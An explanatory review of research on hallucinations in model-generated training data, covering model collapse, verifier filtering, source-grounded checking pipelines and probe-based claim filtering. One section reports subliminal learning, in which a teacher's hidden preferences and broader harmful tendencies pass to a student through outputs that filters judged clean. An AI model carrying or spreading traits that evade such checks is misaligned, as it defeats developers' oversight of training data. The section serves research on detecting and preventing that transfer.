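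*The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* (Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber, 2024) distinguishes relevant additions from irrelevant ones. An addition is relevant only if it is the type of fact the student should extract, such as a birth date for a model that extracts birth dates.

Researchers simulated relevant hallucinations by removing labels and leaving the texts unchanged. Deleting one triple from every example that had at least two cut recall, the share of the facts in the test texts that the student found, from 93.0 to 73.9 per cent. On longer documents, they compared training on a dataset with training on its earlier, less completely labelled version. Recall was 68.8 per cent with the complete labels and 29.6 per cent with the incomplete ones. The irrelevant hallucinations came from a language model, Llama 2, which added extra information to the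 texts. This lowered recall by only two points.

The harm in these experiments was that the students learned to omit facts that were in the text. The facts they did extract remained mostly correct. Precision, the share of extracted facts that were right, dropped by less than two points in the controlled comparison and rose in the comparison with longer documents.

The distinction only partly applies to summarisation. If a model writes the summaries, the student has to reproduce everything in them, so every unsupported addition is relevant. If a model writes the documents, an extra fact does little harm when a good summary would leave it out, but when a good summary would include it, the student learns to skip important content.

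### Correct examples that increased hallucination

A student model can also get worse when every training target is correct. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) gave models a list of random names and asked for a subset, such as the first five whose first name begins with E. A program can produce the correct answer, so none of the 100,000 targets contained a hallucination. The researchers hoped that learning to copy from the list would make models more faithful on real tasks.

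They trained two 2023 models, Orca and Vicuna, either by updating all the weights or by keeping them fixed and learning a string of numbers to attach to the system message (the standing instructions at the start of the input). Some versions were also trained to keep their original behaviour on 50,000 reference prompts. GPT-4 then judged whether the outputs contained anything unsupported. The table gives the average hallucination rate over three tasks: answering search queries from retrieved passages, summarising meetings and writing clinical reports from conversations.

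| Training | Orca (%) | Vicuna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 35.9 |
| All weights, names only | 31.3 | 58.2 |
| All weights, names and reference prompts | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| System message, names only | 23.6 | 48.3 |
| System message, names and reference prompts | 18.3 | 33.4 |

Updating all the weights on the names task made both models hallucinate more, even though they got much better at that task. Jones and colleagues suggest that the models learned incidental features of the task. For example, the correct lists of names never contained a line break, so a model could learn to avoid line breaks and stop after writing "The items are:". The reference prompts reversed the increase in hallucination in Vicuna but not in Orca.

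After full training on the names alone, Vicuna's hallucination rate on clinical reports rose from 50 to 66 per cent. The reports contained fewer medical terms that were absent from the conversation (an average of 1.4 per report, down from 9.4), but also far fewer that came from it (0.2, down from 17.6). A count of unsupported terms alone would have shown a large improvement, even though the reports had lost nearly all their content.

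A faithfulness filter would have kept every name list. The problem was that the training set was so uniform that the model also learned its form, and generated answers that all follow one template could have a similar effect.

### Repeated training on a model's own outputs

In the Samsung experiment, one round of self-training worked about as well as distillation. The risk grows when a developer repeats the process, using each new model to generate the training data for the next. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance when successive models train on more and more generated data.

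Part of the decline comes from sampling. If a model gives a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 times, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The next model then has no example to learn from, so that kind of answer is missing from all later rounds. Rare kinds of answer gradually disappear, while common ones, including common errors, remain. Grounded tasks have some protection because the manual or article stays the same from round to round, but the way the model uses it can still drift.

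Researchers disagree about whether real data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work showing that a large enough share of real data keeps repeated training stable. It also cites studies that found collapse in models trained on a mix of real and generated data, and arguments that adding generated data to the existing data only delays collapse.

Another remedy is to check the outputs in each round. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this for linear regression, where a model estimates a set of numbers θ* from examples of the form y = xᵀθ* + noise. The model generates new examples, and an outside verifier with its own idea of the answer, θ_c, accepts an example if

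|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where r and σ_c set how much error the verifier tolerates. The next model trains only on the accepted examples. Yi and colleagues proved that this can improve the model at first, but that over many rounds the model's estimate converges to θ_c. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model gets there, but not where it ends up.

If a number's true value is 2 and a verifier estimates it at 2.2, a model that starts at 3 improves until it settles near 2.2, but a model that starts at 2.05 gets worse. In the same way, many rounds of filtering may leave a student model with the kinds of errors its verifier misses.

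Yi and colleagues also trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own images 40 times. When a verifier checked the images each round, the digits became about as clear as those of a generator trained on 60,000 real images, but without the verifier they degenerated badly. The researchers report that results from fine-tuning a small language model on XSum also agreed with the theory. Checking each round can therefore prevent collapse, but the gains last only to the extent that the verifier is right.

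The check also has to cover everything the student learns from, including the reasoning before the final answer. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model for a correct final answer, whatever its reasoning contains. Six open models trained this way on questions about stories or general knowledge, and between 27 and 55 per cent of the sentences in their reasoning contained a false statement. The researchers turned false statements from rewarded responses into multiple-choice questions. After training, the models picked the false statement 4.8 percentage points more often on average than before, compared with 0.2 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. On general-knowledge questions, correcting the false statement later in the reasoning made almost no difference.

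This experiment measured what models recall without a source, so it concerns factuality. But the same gap could appear in grounded generation if a developer filters only by the final answer and then also trains the student on the teacher's reasoning.

### Traits that pass through clean data

Filtering relies on the assumption that whatever a student learns from a target is visible in the target. Cloud and colleagues found an exception in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a copy of the same model, without the prompt, on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.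 Broader harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way.

Whether the student and teacher start from the same weights seems to matter most. According to Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Cloud and colleagues proved that when they do, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its content, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes transfer between different models as less consistent, but possible when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

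Gisler and colleagues tested whether the effect survives something close to a faithfulness filter. The teacher, a version of GPT-4.1 nano with a favourite animal, paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model scored how faithfully each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. A different judge later rejected only about 2 per cent of those kept. Students trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases preferred the teacher's favourite more often than students of a teacher that had no favourite, by 19 points for dolphins and 11 points for eagles. The difference was below 3 points for wolves and elephants, and it wasn't significant for owls. Students picked up the dolphin preference almost as strongly when the paraphrased sentences insulted dolphins.

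News summaries can also pass a preference to the model trained on them. Egan and colleagues prompted Qwen 2.5 7B to love a particular animal, had it write summaries, filtered out any mention of the animal, and fine-tuned another copy of the model on the result. The love of whales transferred almost every time, but the love of giraffes did not transfer at all.

The effect is fragile, though. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and not when they updated all of a model's weights. Its strength depended on the number of added weights and on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers about favourite animals when it had the same system message as in training, but in only 13 per cent when it had no system message, compared with 9 per cent before training.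 Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

None of these experiments tested whether unfaithfulness passes from teacher to student, so nobody has shown that a habit of adding unsupported content can pass through targets that contain none, though it might, since broader bad behaviour can. A researcher could prompt one copy of a model to embellish its summaries and another to stick to the source, keep only the summaries that people judge fully supported, and train a separate student on the same number of summaries from each copy. If the student trained on the embellishing copy's summaries hallucinated more, even a perfect filter would not be enough when teacher and student are the same model. Gisler and colleagues suggest that developers keep track of which model wrote their data and test that model directly for unwanted traits.

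## Filtering generated examples against their source

The most direct way to keep a teacher's unsupported claims out of the training data is to check each example against its source. For question answering, a typical pipeline has six steps:

1. Choose a passage, such as the section of a television manual about the sleep timer.
2. Have a model write a question about the passage and an answer based on it.
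3. Store a link from the example to the passage.
4. Split the answer into claims and have a checker estimate how well the passage supports each one.
5. Compare the share of supported claims with a threshold.
6. Keep the example if it passes. Otherwise reject, shorten or repair it.

Developers sometimes skip the third step and then have to search for the passage behind each answer. If the search returns the section on the wake-up timer instead, the checker will reject correct claims.

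*Genie* (Yehudai, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) describes an early pipeline of this kind, although it checked each example as a whole. An open model, Falcon-40B, generated questions and answers from Wikipedia passages. Three filters then removed badly formatted examples, examples that an entailment model classified as unsupported, and examples that scored below 0.5 on a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response.

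Annotators examined 100 examples from the unfiltered data and 100 from the filtered data. The share of faithful answers rose from 53 to 76 per cent, and the share that addressed the question rose from 80 to 98 per cent. Annotators described many of the faults in the remaining 24 per cent of unfaithful answers as subtle, and some were additions that turned out to be true.

### What a checker's errors leave behind

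Suppose a model generates 1,000 examples and 20 per cent are unfaithful. The checker catches 80 per cent of the unfaithful examples and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the faithful ones.

| | Generated | Rejected | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 800 | 80 | 720 |
| Unfaithful | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 | 760 |

Of the 760 examples kept, 40 are unfaithful, or 5.3 per cent. In general, if a share p of the examples is unfaithful, and the checker catches a share r of those and wrongly rejects a share f of the rest, the unfaithful share after filtering is

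u = p(1 − r) / [ p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f) ]

The result of filtering depends heavily on the generating model. If half of the generated examples are unfaithful, 18 per cent of those that pass the checker are still unfaithful. With a better generator, whose examples are only 2 per cent unfaithful, the same checker lowers the rate to about 0.5 per cent, but 98 of the 114 examples it rejects are faithful.

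The formula can also be rearranged to estimate how selective a filter was:

u / (1 − u) = p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

In the Genie data, the share of unfaithful answers fell from 47 to 24 per cent after filtering. An unfaithful answer was therefore about 36 per cent as likely to pass the filter as a faithful one, although this is a rough estimate based on samples of 100.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, used the same two acceptance rates to analyse a simple classifier that learns from generated labels. Let φ be the share of correct labels that the filter accepts and ψ the share of wrong ones. They proved that, with unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

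p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if the share is above it. For the checker in the example, φ is 0.9 and ψ is 0.2, so p* is about 0.82. At that point, exactly half of the labels that pass the filter are wrong.

This result is too optimistic for grounded generation. A classifier choosing between two labels can still learn the correct labels when a minority are wrong, because the correct ones outnumber them. But a language model learns how often its targets contain each kind of addition, as the summarisers in the Cochrane experiment did with dates, so even a small minority of flawed targets can affect its outputs.

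### Longer answers

A small error rate per claim adds up over a long answer. If each claim has a probability e of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The checker's false alarms add up in the same way. The table assumes that 3 per cent of claims are unsupported, and that the checker catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of supported claims. The filter rejects any answer with a flagged claim.

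| Claims per answer | Unfaithful before filtering (%) | Faithful answers wrongly rejected (%) | All answers kept (%) | Unfaithful after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 10 | 80 | 3 |
| 10 | 26 | 18 | 64 | 6 |
| 20 | 46 | 33 | 41 | 12 |

The filter rejects a third of the faithful 20-claim answers, and the long answers it keeps are still four times as likely to be unfaithful as the short ones. If half the answers in the pool have 5 claims and half have 20, the longer ones make up only 34 per cent of the filtered data. Accepting answers with one flagged claim would keep more of the long ones but also let more unsupported claims through.

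A strict filter may reject almost everything when the generating model is weak. In *Information-Theoretic Distillation for Reference-less Summarization*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2024) started with Pythia-2.8B, a small model that couldn't reliably summarise. They had it write news-style text and treated the first one to five sentences as a summary of the rest. XSum uses the opening lines of BBC articles in a similar way, but Jung, Lu and colleagues then filtered their pairs.

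Their faithfulness filter needed no entailment labels. They hid some words of the summary y and had a language model predict them, once with the document x and once without it. A pair passed if

log [ p(y | y_masked, x) / p(y | y_masked) ] > τ

where τ is the threshold. If the document makes the hidden words much easier to predict, the summary probably came from it. Two further filters required the summary to be short and to help predict hidden words in the document.

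Only 0.9 per cent of the first candidates passed all three filters. At that rate, the researchers would have needed more than 15 million candidates to get the 140,000 pairs in their initial dataset. They therefore trained Pythia on the pairs that had passed, which greatly increased its pass rate. Repeating this several times raised the rate further but made the data less varied.

### Dropping examples or deleting claims

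Deleting only the flagged claims keeps far more text than dropping whole answers. In the 20-claim case above, dropping answers removes 59 per cent of them, while deleting flagged claims keeps every answer and removes about 4 per cent of the claims. About 11 per cent of the shortened answers still contain an unsupported claim, which is almost the same share as when whole answers are dropped.

In the Cochrane data too, deleting flawed sentences kept nearly all the examples, while dropping examples with flawed targets left very few. Dropping makes more sense when examples are easy to generate and most of them pass the filter.

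Deletion can damage the examples that remain. A sentence that begins "It then goes into standby" makes no sense if the sentence before it is deleted. Merging the remaining claims into a new text, as in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, avoids this.

The checker can also delete the wrong sentences. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) describes a filter that deleted sentences from chart summaries when it judged that the chart's data didn't entail them. It made the right deletions in 69 of the 100 filtered summaries that were checked.

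In *Improving Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization* (2024), training a summariser on the shorter targets left by strict sentence-level filtering improved it on most measures of factual consistency. Its summaries also became shorter, copied more of the source's wording and overlapped less with the human-written summaries. The lower overlap isn't necessarily a fault, since the human-written summaries can contain unsupported content.

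### Checking against the exact passage

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Lexsi Labs tested most parts of this pipeline in June 2026. They took 1,500 passages from commercial contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia, and had three versions of the open model Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, write questions and answers from them. Each version produced about 8,000 examples. The researchers deliberately added faults to about 20 per cent of the examples, such as contradictions of the passage or material from the wrong subject.

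Every example had to pass two checks. For faithfulness, a judge model compared the answer's claims with the passage, and the answer had to score at least 0.8. For quality, the judge rated the answer without seeing the passage, and the threshold was 0.7.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether the stored link to the passage helps by running the gates on 3,507 responses from FaithDial, a labelled dataset of conversations based on source texts. They gave the judge the exact source, a passage found by a search, or no source. The table shows F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted responses that were faithful) and recall (the share of faithful responses that the judge accepted).

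| Evidence | F1, 14B judge | F1, 27B judge | F1, 35B judge | Precision, 35B judge | Recall, 35B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact passage | 0.494 | 0.594 | 0.614 | 0.588 | 0.642 |
| Retrieved passage | 0.514 | 0.573 | 0.590 | 0.566 | 0.615 |
| None (quality score) | 0.291 | 0.185 | 0.184 | 0.272 | 0.140 |

Using the exact passage instead of retrieved ones helped the two larger judges slightly and did not help the smallest. With CheckEval, which has the judge work through a checklist, it helped all three, by 0.02 to 0.06. Skipping retrieval also saved time. For the smallest judge, the CheckEval test took 162 seconds with exact passages and 360 with retrieved ones. Storing a link to the exact passage takes almost no resources, so these small gains justify it.

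The judge in the last row had no passage and was rating quality instead of support, and either difference could explain the low scores. The scores still show that a general quality score is a poor substitute for a source check. Filtering by the largest judge's quality score rejected 86 per cent of the faithful responses.

Of the responses that the best gate in the table accepted, 41 per cent were unfaithful. FaithDial is a hard test, though, because most of its responses are unfaithful. Another method accepted 98 per cent of the faithful responses with a precision of only 0.29, so faithful responses can make up no more than about 30 per cent of the test. The best gate therefore at least roughly doubled the share of faithful responses.

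### Faithfulness and quality rejections

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran both gates on the generated examples. With the largest judge, the gates rejected these shares of each generator's output:

| Generator | Faithfulness gate only (%) | Quality gate only (%) | Both gates (%) | Accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 7.3 | 32.3 | 18.4 | 42.1 |
| 4B | 6.5 | 38.6 | 21.6 | 33.3 |
| 8B | 8.5 | 36.6 | 17.8 | 37.1 |

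They measured the overlap by dividing the number of examples that both gates rejected by the number that at least one rejected. The result was between 0.28 and 0.32, so they concluded that the gates catch largely different faults.

The overlap is small mainly because the quality gate rejected so many examples. Of the examples that failed the faithfulness gate, 68 to 77 per cent also failed the quality gate. The faithfulness gate still removed 15 to 19 per cent of the examples that passed the quality gate, so a developer who cares about faithfulness needs this check.

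When faults were deliberately inserted into the two larger generators' text, the gates caught 82 to 90 per cent of the contradictions, but only 28 to 42 per cent of the faults in how an answer followed its instruction. For the smallest generator, they caught no more than 30 per cent of the contradictions. The judges were the same, so the inserted contradictions may have been less clear in the smallest generator's text.

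### Repair and simple retries

The simplest way to retry a rejected example is to have the generator answer the original prompt again, up to five times, until an answer passes both gates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared this with a repair procedure that depends on how badly the example failed.

If the faithfulness score was below 0.5, the procedure first retried with a stricter prompt that told the generator to rely only on the passage. If the score was higher, the procedure treated the failure as chance and retried at three temperatures, which control how random the output is. If the retries failed, it wrote a new question. For examples that failed the quality gate, the generator rewrote the answer once, using the judge's criticism.

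The table gives the results with the 14B judge.

| Generator | Accepted, repair (%) | Accepted, retries (%) | Failed examples recovered, repair (%) | Failed examples recovered, retries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 71.6 | 68.4 | 32.5 | 24.9 |
| 4B | 85.8 | 73.6 | 66.3 | 36.4 |
| 8B | 88.5 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 34.6 |

Repair increased the number of accepted examples at all three generator sizes, and the larger generators benefited most. In total, the pipeline accepted 19,940 examples with repair and 14,047 without it, a gain of 42 per cent.

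The researchers also report that repair caught far more of the deliberate faults than simple retries did, with 89 per cent against 49 per cent for the 8B generator. This comparison looks unsound because the 89 per cent probably includes examples that the pipeline later repaired and accepted, whereas the figures for simple retries match the final rejections. The same results show repair rejecting 29 per cent of examples without deliberate faults, which would mean it rejected about 41 per cent of all examples. But it accepted 88.5 per cent of them, and the 41 per cent is close to the 42 per cent that failed before any repair.

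Any method that keeps trying until an answer passes also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the passage doesn't answer the question, so every attempt is unfaithful, and the checker accepts 20 per cent of unfaithful answers. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of six attempts passes is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 per cent. A developer could limit this risk by using a different checker for the final decision.

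### The effect on the trained model

Finally, Bhattacharjee and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each version of the data and tested it on 1,400 new instructions. The table gives their faithfulness score for each version.

| Training data | 1.7B generator | 4B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.853 |
| Faithfulness gate | 0.858 | 0.855 | 0.853 |
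| Quality gate | 0.860 | 0.855 | 0.853 |
| Both gates | 0.861 | 0.857 | 0.854 |
| Both gates, with repair | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.854 |

Using both gates raised the score by 0.007 for the smallest generator and hardly at all for the larger ones. The faithfulness gate did no better than the quality gate, which did not take the passage as input.

However, the score is BERTScore, which is a poor measure of faithfulness. It matches each word in the output with the most similar word in the source and measures how close they are in meaning. An answer that gives the sleep timer's limit as 240 minutes would score almost as high as one that correctly gives 180, because the rest of the wording is the same. Copying a longer part of the passage would raise the score without making the answer any better supported. Such copying might explain the gain from repair, since the stricter prompt pushes the generator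 towards the passage's wording.

The differences between filters may also be noise, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues call them too small to matter in practice. The amount of training data also varied, with about 5,000 examples for the faithfulness gate and about 3,000 for the other versions. The choice of generator had a clearer effect. Without filtering, moving from the smallest to the largest generator raised ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers, from 0.523 to 0.573, while the largest gain from filtering or repair was 0.016.

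The study is therefore better evidence on how to build a filter than on how filtering affects hallucination. Measuring that effect would require checking the trained models' answers claim by claim, preferably with human reviewers.

### A banking assistant

*FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in use at more than 40 financial institutions. It answers customers' questions from retrieved passages, which it cites. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on 98,648 examples, of which 16,773 came from company filings to the American financial regulator.

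To make these, the researchers cut the filings into passages of 400 to 600 tokens and had a model write questions at four levels of difficulty. The model then rephrased the questions to sound like real searches, such as "min credit score for mortgage", and wrote each answer, with citations, from the original question and its passage. The researchers mixed each passage with three to seven others on similar subjects so the student had to learn to find the right one.

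The largest part of the training data was a public set of generated questions and cited answers. The researchers filtered it with JudgeLM, a model that scores answers from 1 to 10, and dropped any that scored below 5. JudgeLM rates general quality, so a fluent answer with one unsupported detail could easily pass.

They also added 17,795 questions whose passages didn't contain the answer, with "I don't know" as the target. There were about 22 of these questions for every 100 other examples, a ratio they chose after trying values from 10 to 30 per cent.

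The table compares the models on 258 banking questions. Citation quality is a score from GPT-4.1 that includes faithfulness to the passages.

| Model | Answer quality (1–10) | Citation quality (0–100) | "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, not fine-tuned | 5.70 | 80.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.72 | 70.8 | 20.2 |
| FinRAG-12B | 6.21 | 73.1 | 12.0 |

Fine-tuning improved answer quality but lowered citation quality by seven points. Katerenchuk and colleagues attribute the drop to the original model citing many passages, whether or not they were relevant. The same model, JudgeLM, filtered part of the data and scored answer quality.

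The order of training strongly affected how often the model refused to answer and how often those refusals were correct. When the researchers mixed all the data, the model declined 46.5 per cent of the questions, and only 39 per cent of those refusals were correct. When they trained first on the public and filing data and then on the rest, the model declined 13.2 per cent, and 56 per cent of those refusals were correct.

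At one large credit union, FinRAG-12B resolved 84.5 per cent of customers' queries, compared with 77.4 per cent for the model it replaced. This is good evidence that the whole system works. But the researchers didn't train a version on unfiltered data, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

### Comparisons with unfiltered data

Genie has the same gap, because Yehudai and colleagues didn't train a student on the unfiltered examples. They found that students trained on their filtered data were more faithful than students trained on the same amount of human-written data.

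*Referee* (Sclar, West and colleagues, 2022) did make that comparison for summaries of single sentences. The researchers first trained the much smaller GPT-2 Large on summaries written by GPT-3. GPT-2 Large then summarised 40,000 new sentences, and the researchers filtered the results and trained it again, for three rounds in all. One filter required the sentence to entail its summary, and another allowed only shorter and shorter summaries.

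With the entailment filter, about 10 per cent of the final student's summaries didn't follow from the source sentence, compared with about 21 per cent without it. This is a larger effect than in most of the other experiments, but the same entailment model filtered the data and scored the students, which probably exaggerates the gain. In a human evaluation, the filtered student was about as faithful as GPT-3, but the evaluation didn't include the unfiltered student. The experiment also had no student trained on a random sample of the same size, unlike the experiment with BBC summaries in 45 languages.

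*Less is More* (2024), a study of image descriptions, has better controls. The source is a picture, and a hallucination is a described object that the picture doesn't contain. The filter scored each example by its likely effect on how the model learns when to stop writing, and removed the highest-scoring ones. It didn't check descriptions against pictures. For comparison, the researchers removed the same share of the data at random or removed the lowest-scoring examples.

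| Removed from training | Descriptions with an absent object (%) | Share of mentioned objects that are absent (%) | Objects in the picture that were mentioned (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.4 | 13.8 | 64.8 | 57.8 |
| Highest-scoring 20% | 27.0 | 10.6 | 58.9 | 45.5 |
| Random 20% | 35.5 | 11.8 | 61.9 | 68.9 |
| Lowest-scoring 20% | 46.6 | 18.9 | 68.6 | 100.6 |

By the first measure, filtering helped a lot and random removal had no effect. But the filtered model's descriptions were a fifth shorter than those of the model trained on everything, and they mentioned fewer of the objects in the picture. The second measure accounts for this by counting errors per object mentioned. On that measure, the filtered model beat the model trained after random removal by only 1.2 points, so much of the apparent gain came from its shorter, less detailed descriptions.

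Feng and colleagues ran a similar comparison on news summaries, but measured overlap with human summaries instead of hallucination. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of the English part of XL-Sum, then had it summarise all the articles. Selecting the generated summaries closest to the human ones worked best. A student trained on the closest eighth beat one trained on the full set of human summaries.

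Llama 3 summarised better than Llama 2, but it was not the better judge of summaries when there were no human ones to compare against. A student trained on the summaries most predictable to Llama 3 did about as well as one trained on a random selection. When Llama 2 selected from its own summaries in the same way, the student improved on the original model. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 picked examples that were easy to learn from. They recommend estimating a filter's two acceptance rates before training, because these predicted the students' scores better than the judge's own ability did.

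Yi and colleagues repeated a similar selection over 15 rounds with a much smaller model. The overlap between its summaries and the human ones rose at first and then levelled off. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) also cites evidence that training on a checked subset of generated data can work better than training on the unfiltered data, and sometimes better than training on the full human-written set.

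These results support filtering in general, but the summarisation scores don't measure faithfulness. The human summaries in XL-Sum often contain facts missing from the articles. A filter that selects for overlap with those summaries may therefore favour generated summaries that guess the missing facts correctly, even though a check against the source would reject them.

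## Filtering by what the trained model already knows

A developer can also judge a training claim by what the student model already knows, without checking a source. The idea comes from closed-book experiments like those of Gekhman and colleagues, in which models that learned unfamiliar facts later gave more wrong answers. If unfamiliar claims cause these errors, the developer should keep only claims the student already appears to believe, even if some of them are false.

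### A probe for familiar claims

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tested this on three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They wrote biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms from memory, so the results concern factuality. For each model, the researchers built training data in five steps:

1. They had the model write ten documents about each person, title or term.
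2. They had Mistral split the documents into atomic claims.
3. They fed each claim back into the model they were going to train, and a probe predicted whether it was true.
4. They deleted the claims that the probe rejected.
5. They had Llama 3 8B merge the remaining claims into a paragraph. If none remained, the target became a refusal, such as an apology for not knowing much about the person.

The probe is a logistic regression on the model's hidden states, which are the numbers a network computes for each token on the way to its prediction. If h is the hidden state of a claim's last token in a middle layer, the probe estimates

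P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · h))

where w is a list of weights learned from labelled claims. The labels came from MiniCheck, which compared claims about a separate group of people (250 for the biographies) with Wikipedia. The method therefore still needs some reference documents. But the probe sees no document about the person whose claims it judges, so it depends on how the model represents each claim. The researchers call this the model's belief, which is a convenient name for a statistical pattern.

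### Generated text compared with Wikipedia

The researchers compared the probe with an external filter that used MiniCheck to keep only the generated claims that Wikipedia supported. They also trained on Wikipedia text itself, known as gold data, with and without the probe.

The probe rejected more claims than MiniCheck did, so the training texts filtered with it would have been shorter. To prevent this, the researchers used the same number of claims about each person in every version. For example, if the four versions had 20, 12, 9 and 7 claims left about a person, they used 7 in each. As a further comparison, they chose the same number of generated claims at random.

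The table shows the results for Mistral's biographies. Factuality is the share of claims that MiniCheck found supported by Wikipedia.

| Training data | Factuality (%) | Claims per answer | Abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6 | 63.1 | 1.2 |
| Gold | 54.9 | 10.1 | 26.9 |
| Gold, filtered by the probe | 66.9 | 10.6 | 32.2 |
| Generated, random claims | 53.4 | 12.5 | 28.5 |
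| Generated, filtered by MiniCheck | 69.5 | 11.2 | 27.6 |
| Generated, filtered by the probe | 76.6 | 10.5 | 29.3 |

Training on randomly chosen claims produced 24 of the 47 points gained, so about half of the improvement did not depend on which claims the filter kept. Shorter answers and more refusals probably explain much of that half. MiniCheck's filter added another 16 points, and the probe added 7 more. MiniCheck also scored the final answers, which should have favoured the model trained on MiniCheck's selection, although the probe had also learned from MiniCheck's labels.

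The other eight combinations of model and subject mostly show the same order:

| Model and subject | No further training | Gold | Gold, probe | Generated, random | Generated, MiniCheck | Generated, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, plots | 13.6 | 34.4 | 64.8 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, medical | 34.6 | 56.8 | 64.1 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Gemma, biographies | 25.5 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
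| Gemma, plots | 28.7 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Gemma, medical | 43.6 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 31.6 | 32.9 | – | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2, plots | 47.4 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama 2, medical | 33.2 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

The probe's advantage over MiniCheck on generated text ranges from almost nothing for Llama 2's plot summaries to about eight points for Mistral's medical explanations. Training on gold data made Gemma and Llama 2 less accurate on plots than no training. On medical terms, though, gold data beat randomly chosen generated claims for Mistral and Llama 2. The probe failed on Llama 2's biographies, where it rejected every gold claim, so that result is missing.

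On short trivia questions, the external filter scored slightly higher for both Mistral (72.9 per cent against 71.0) and Llama 2 (65.8 against 64.8). These gaps are about the same size as the variation between runs.

### What the answers lost

Before training, Mistral wrote about 63 claims per biography, of which roughly 19 were correct. After training on the data the probe selected, it refused 29 per cent of requests. When it did answer, it wrote 10 to 11 claims per biography, of which roughly 8 were correct. Over 100 requests, incorrect claims would fall from about 4,400 to 170, but correct ones would also fall, from about 1,850 to 570.

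The remaining claims could contain very little information. One complete biography was "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." Two annotators rated 100 of these biographies for detail, from 0 for nothing useful to 2 for a solid answer. The average was 0.95, and only 37 received a 2 from both annotators.

### Why less accurate training data helped

About 86 per cent of the claims that the probe kept for Mistral's biographies were correct, according to MiniCheck, but only 64 per cent of those it kept for Gemma's plot summaries were. The external filter's data scores 100 per cent because MiniCheck was used to select it. The real gap is probably smaller, since MiniCheck's ratings matched human labels on only 83 per cent of a set of biographical claims. Even so, models trained on the probe's data gave more accurate answers than models trained on the external filter's data.

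The researchers argue that true but unfamiliar claims do more harm than familiar false ones. In one of their examples, MiniCheck alone accepted the claim that Karl Georg von Raumer, a German geologist, became a professor at the University of Halle. If Mistral had produced this claim partly by luck, training on it would encourage Mistral to name universities for other obscure geologists, and it would usually be wrong.

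If this is right, the probe should help most with people who rarely appear in the model's training data. That data wasn't available, so the researchers tested this by counting how often each name appeared in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text. The prediction held for biographies, where the probe's advantage over MiniCheck with Mistral was 19 points for the rarest quarter of people and 6.5 for the most common. (These gains average more than the 7 points in the main results, so the two analyses must have weighted the answers differently.) It didn't hold for medical terms, where the advantage with Mistral was 10.4 points for the rarest quarter and 10.9 for the most common. For Llama 2's plot summaries, the probe had almost no advantage at any frequency.

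Vagueness is another possible explanation, because a model trained on vague claims will make fewer checkable mistakes. The claims about Raumer that only the probe accepted included "Von Raumer died" and "Raumer published books". In Mistral's biographies, the claims the probe accepted averaged 5.8 words, while those MiniCheck accepted averaged 7.0. The researchers controlled the number of claims but not their level of detail, so separating the two explanations would require matching the claims on both.

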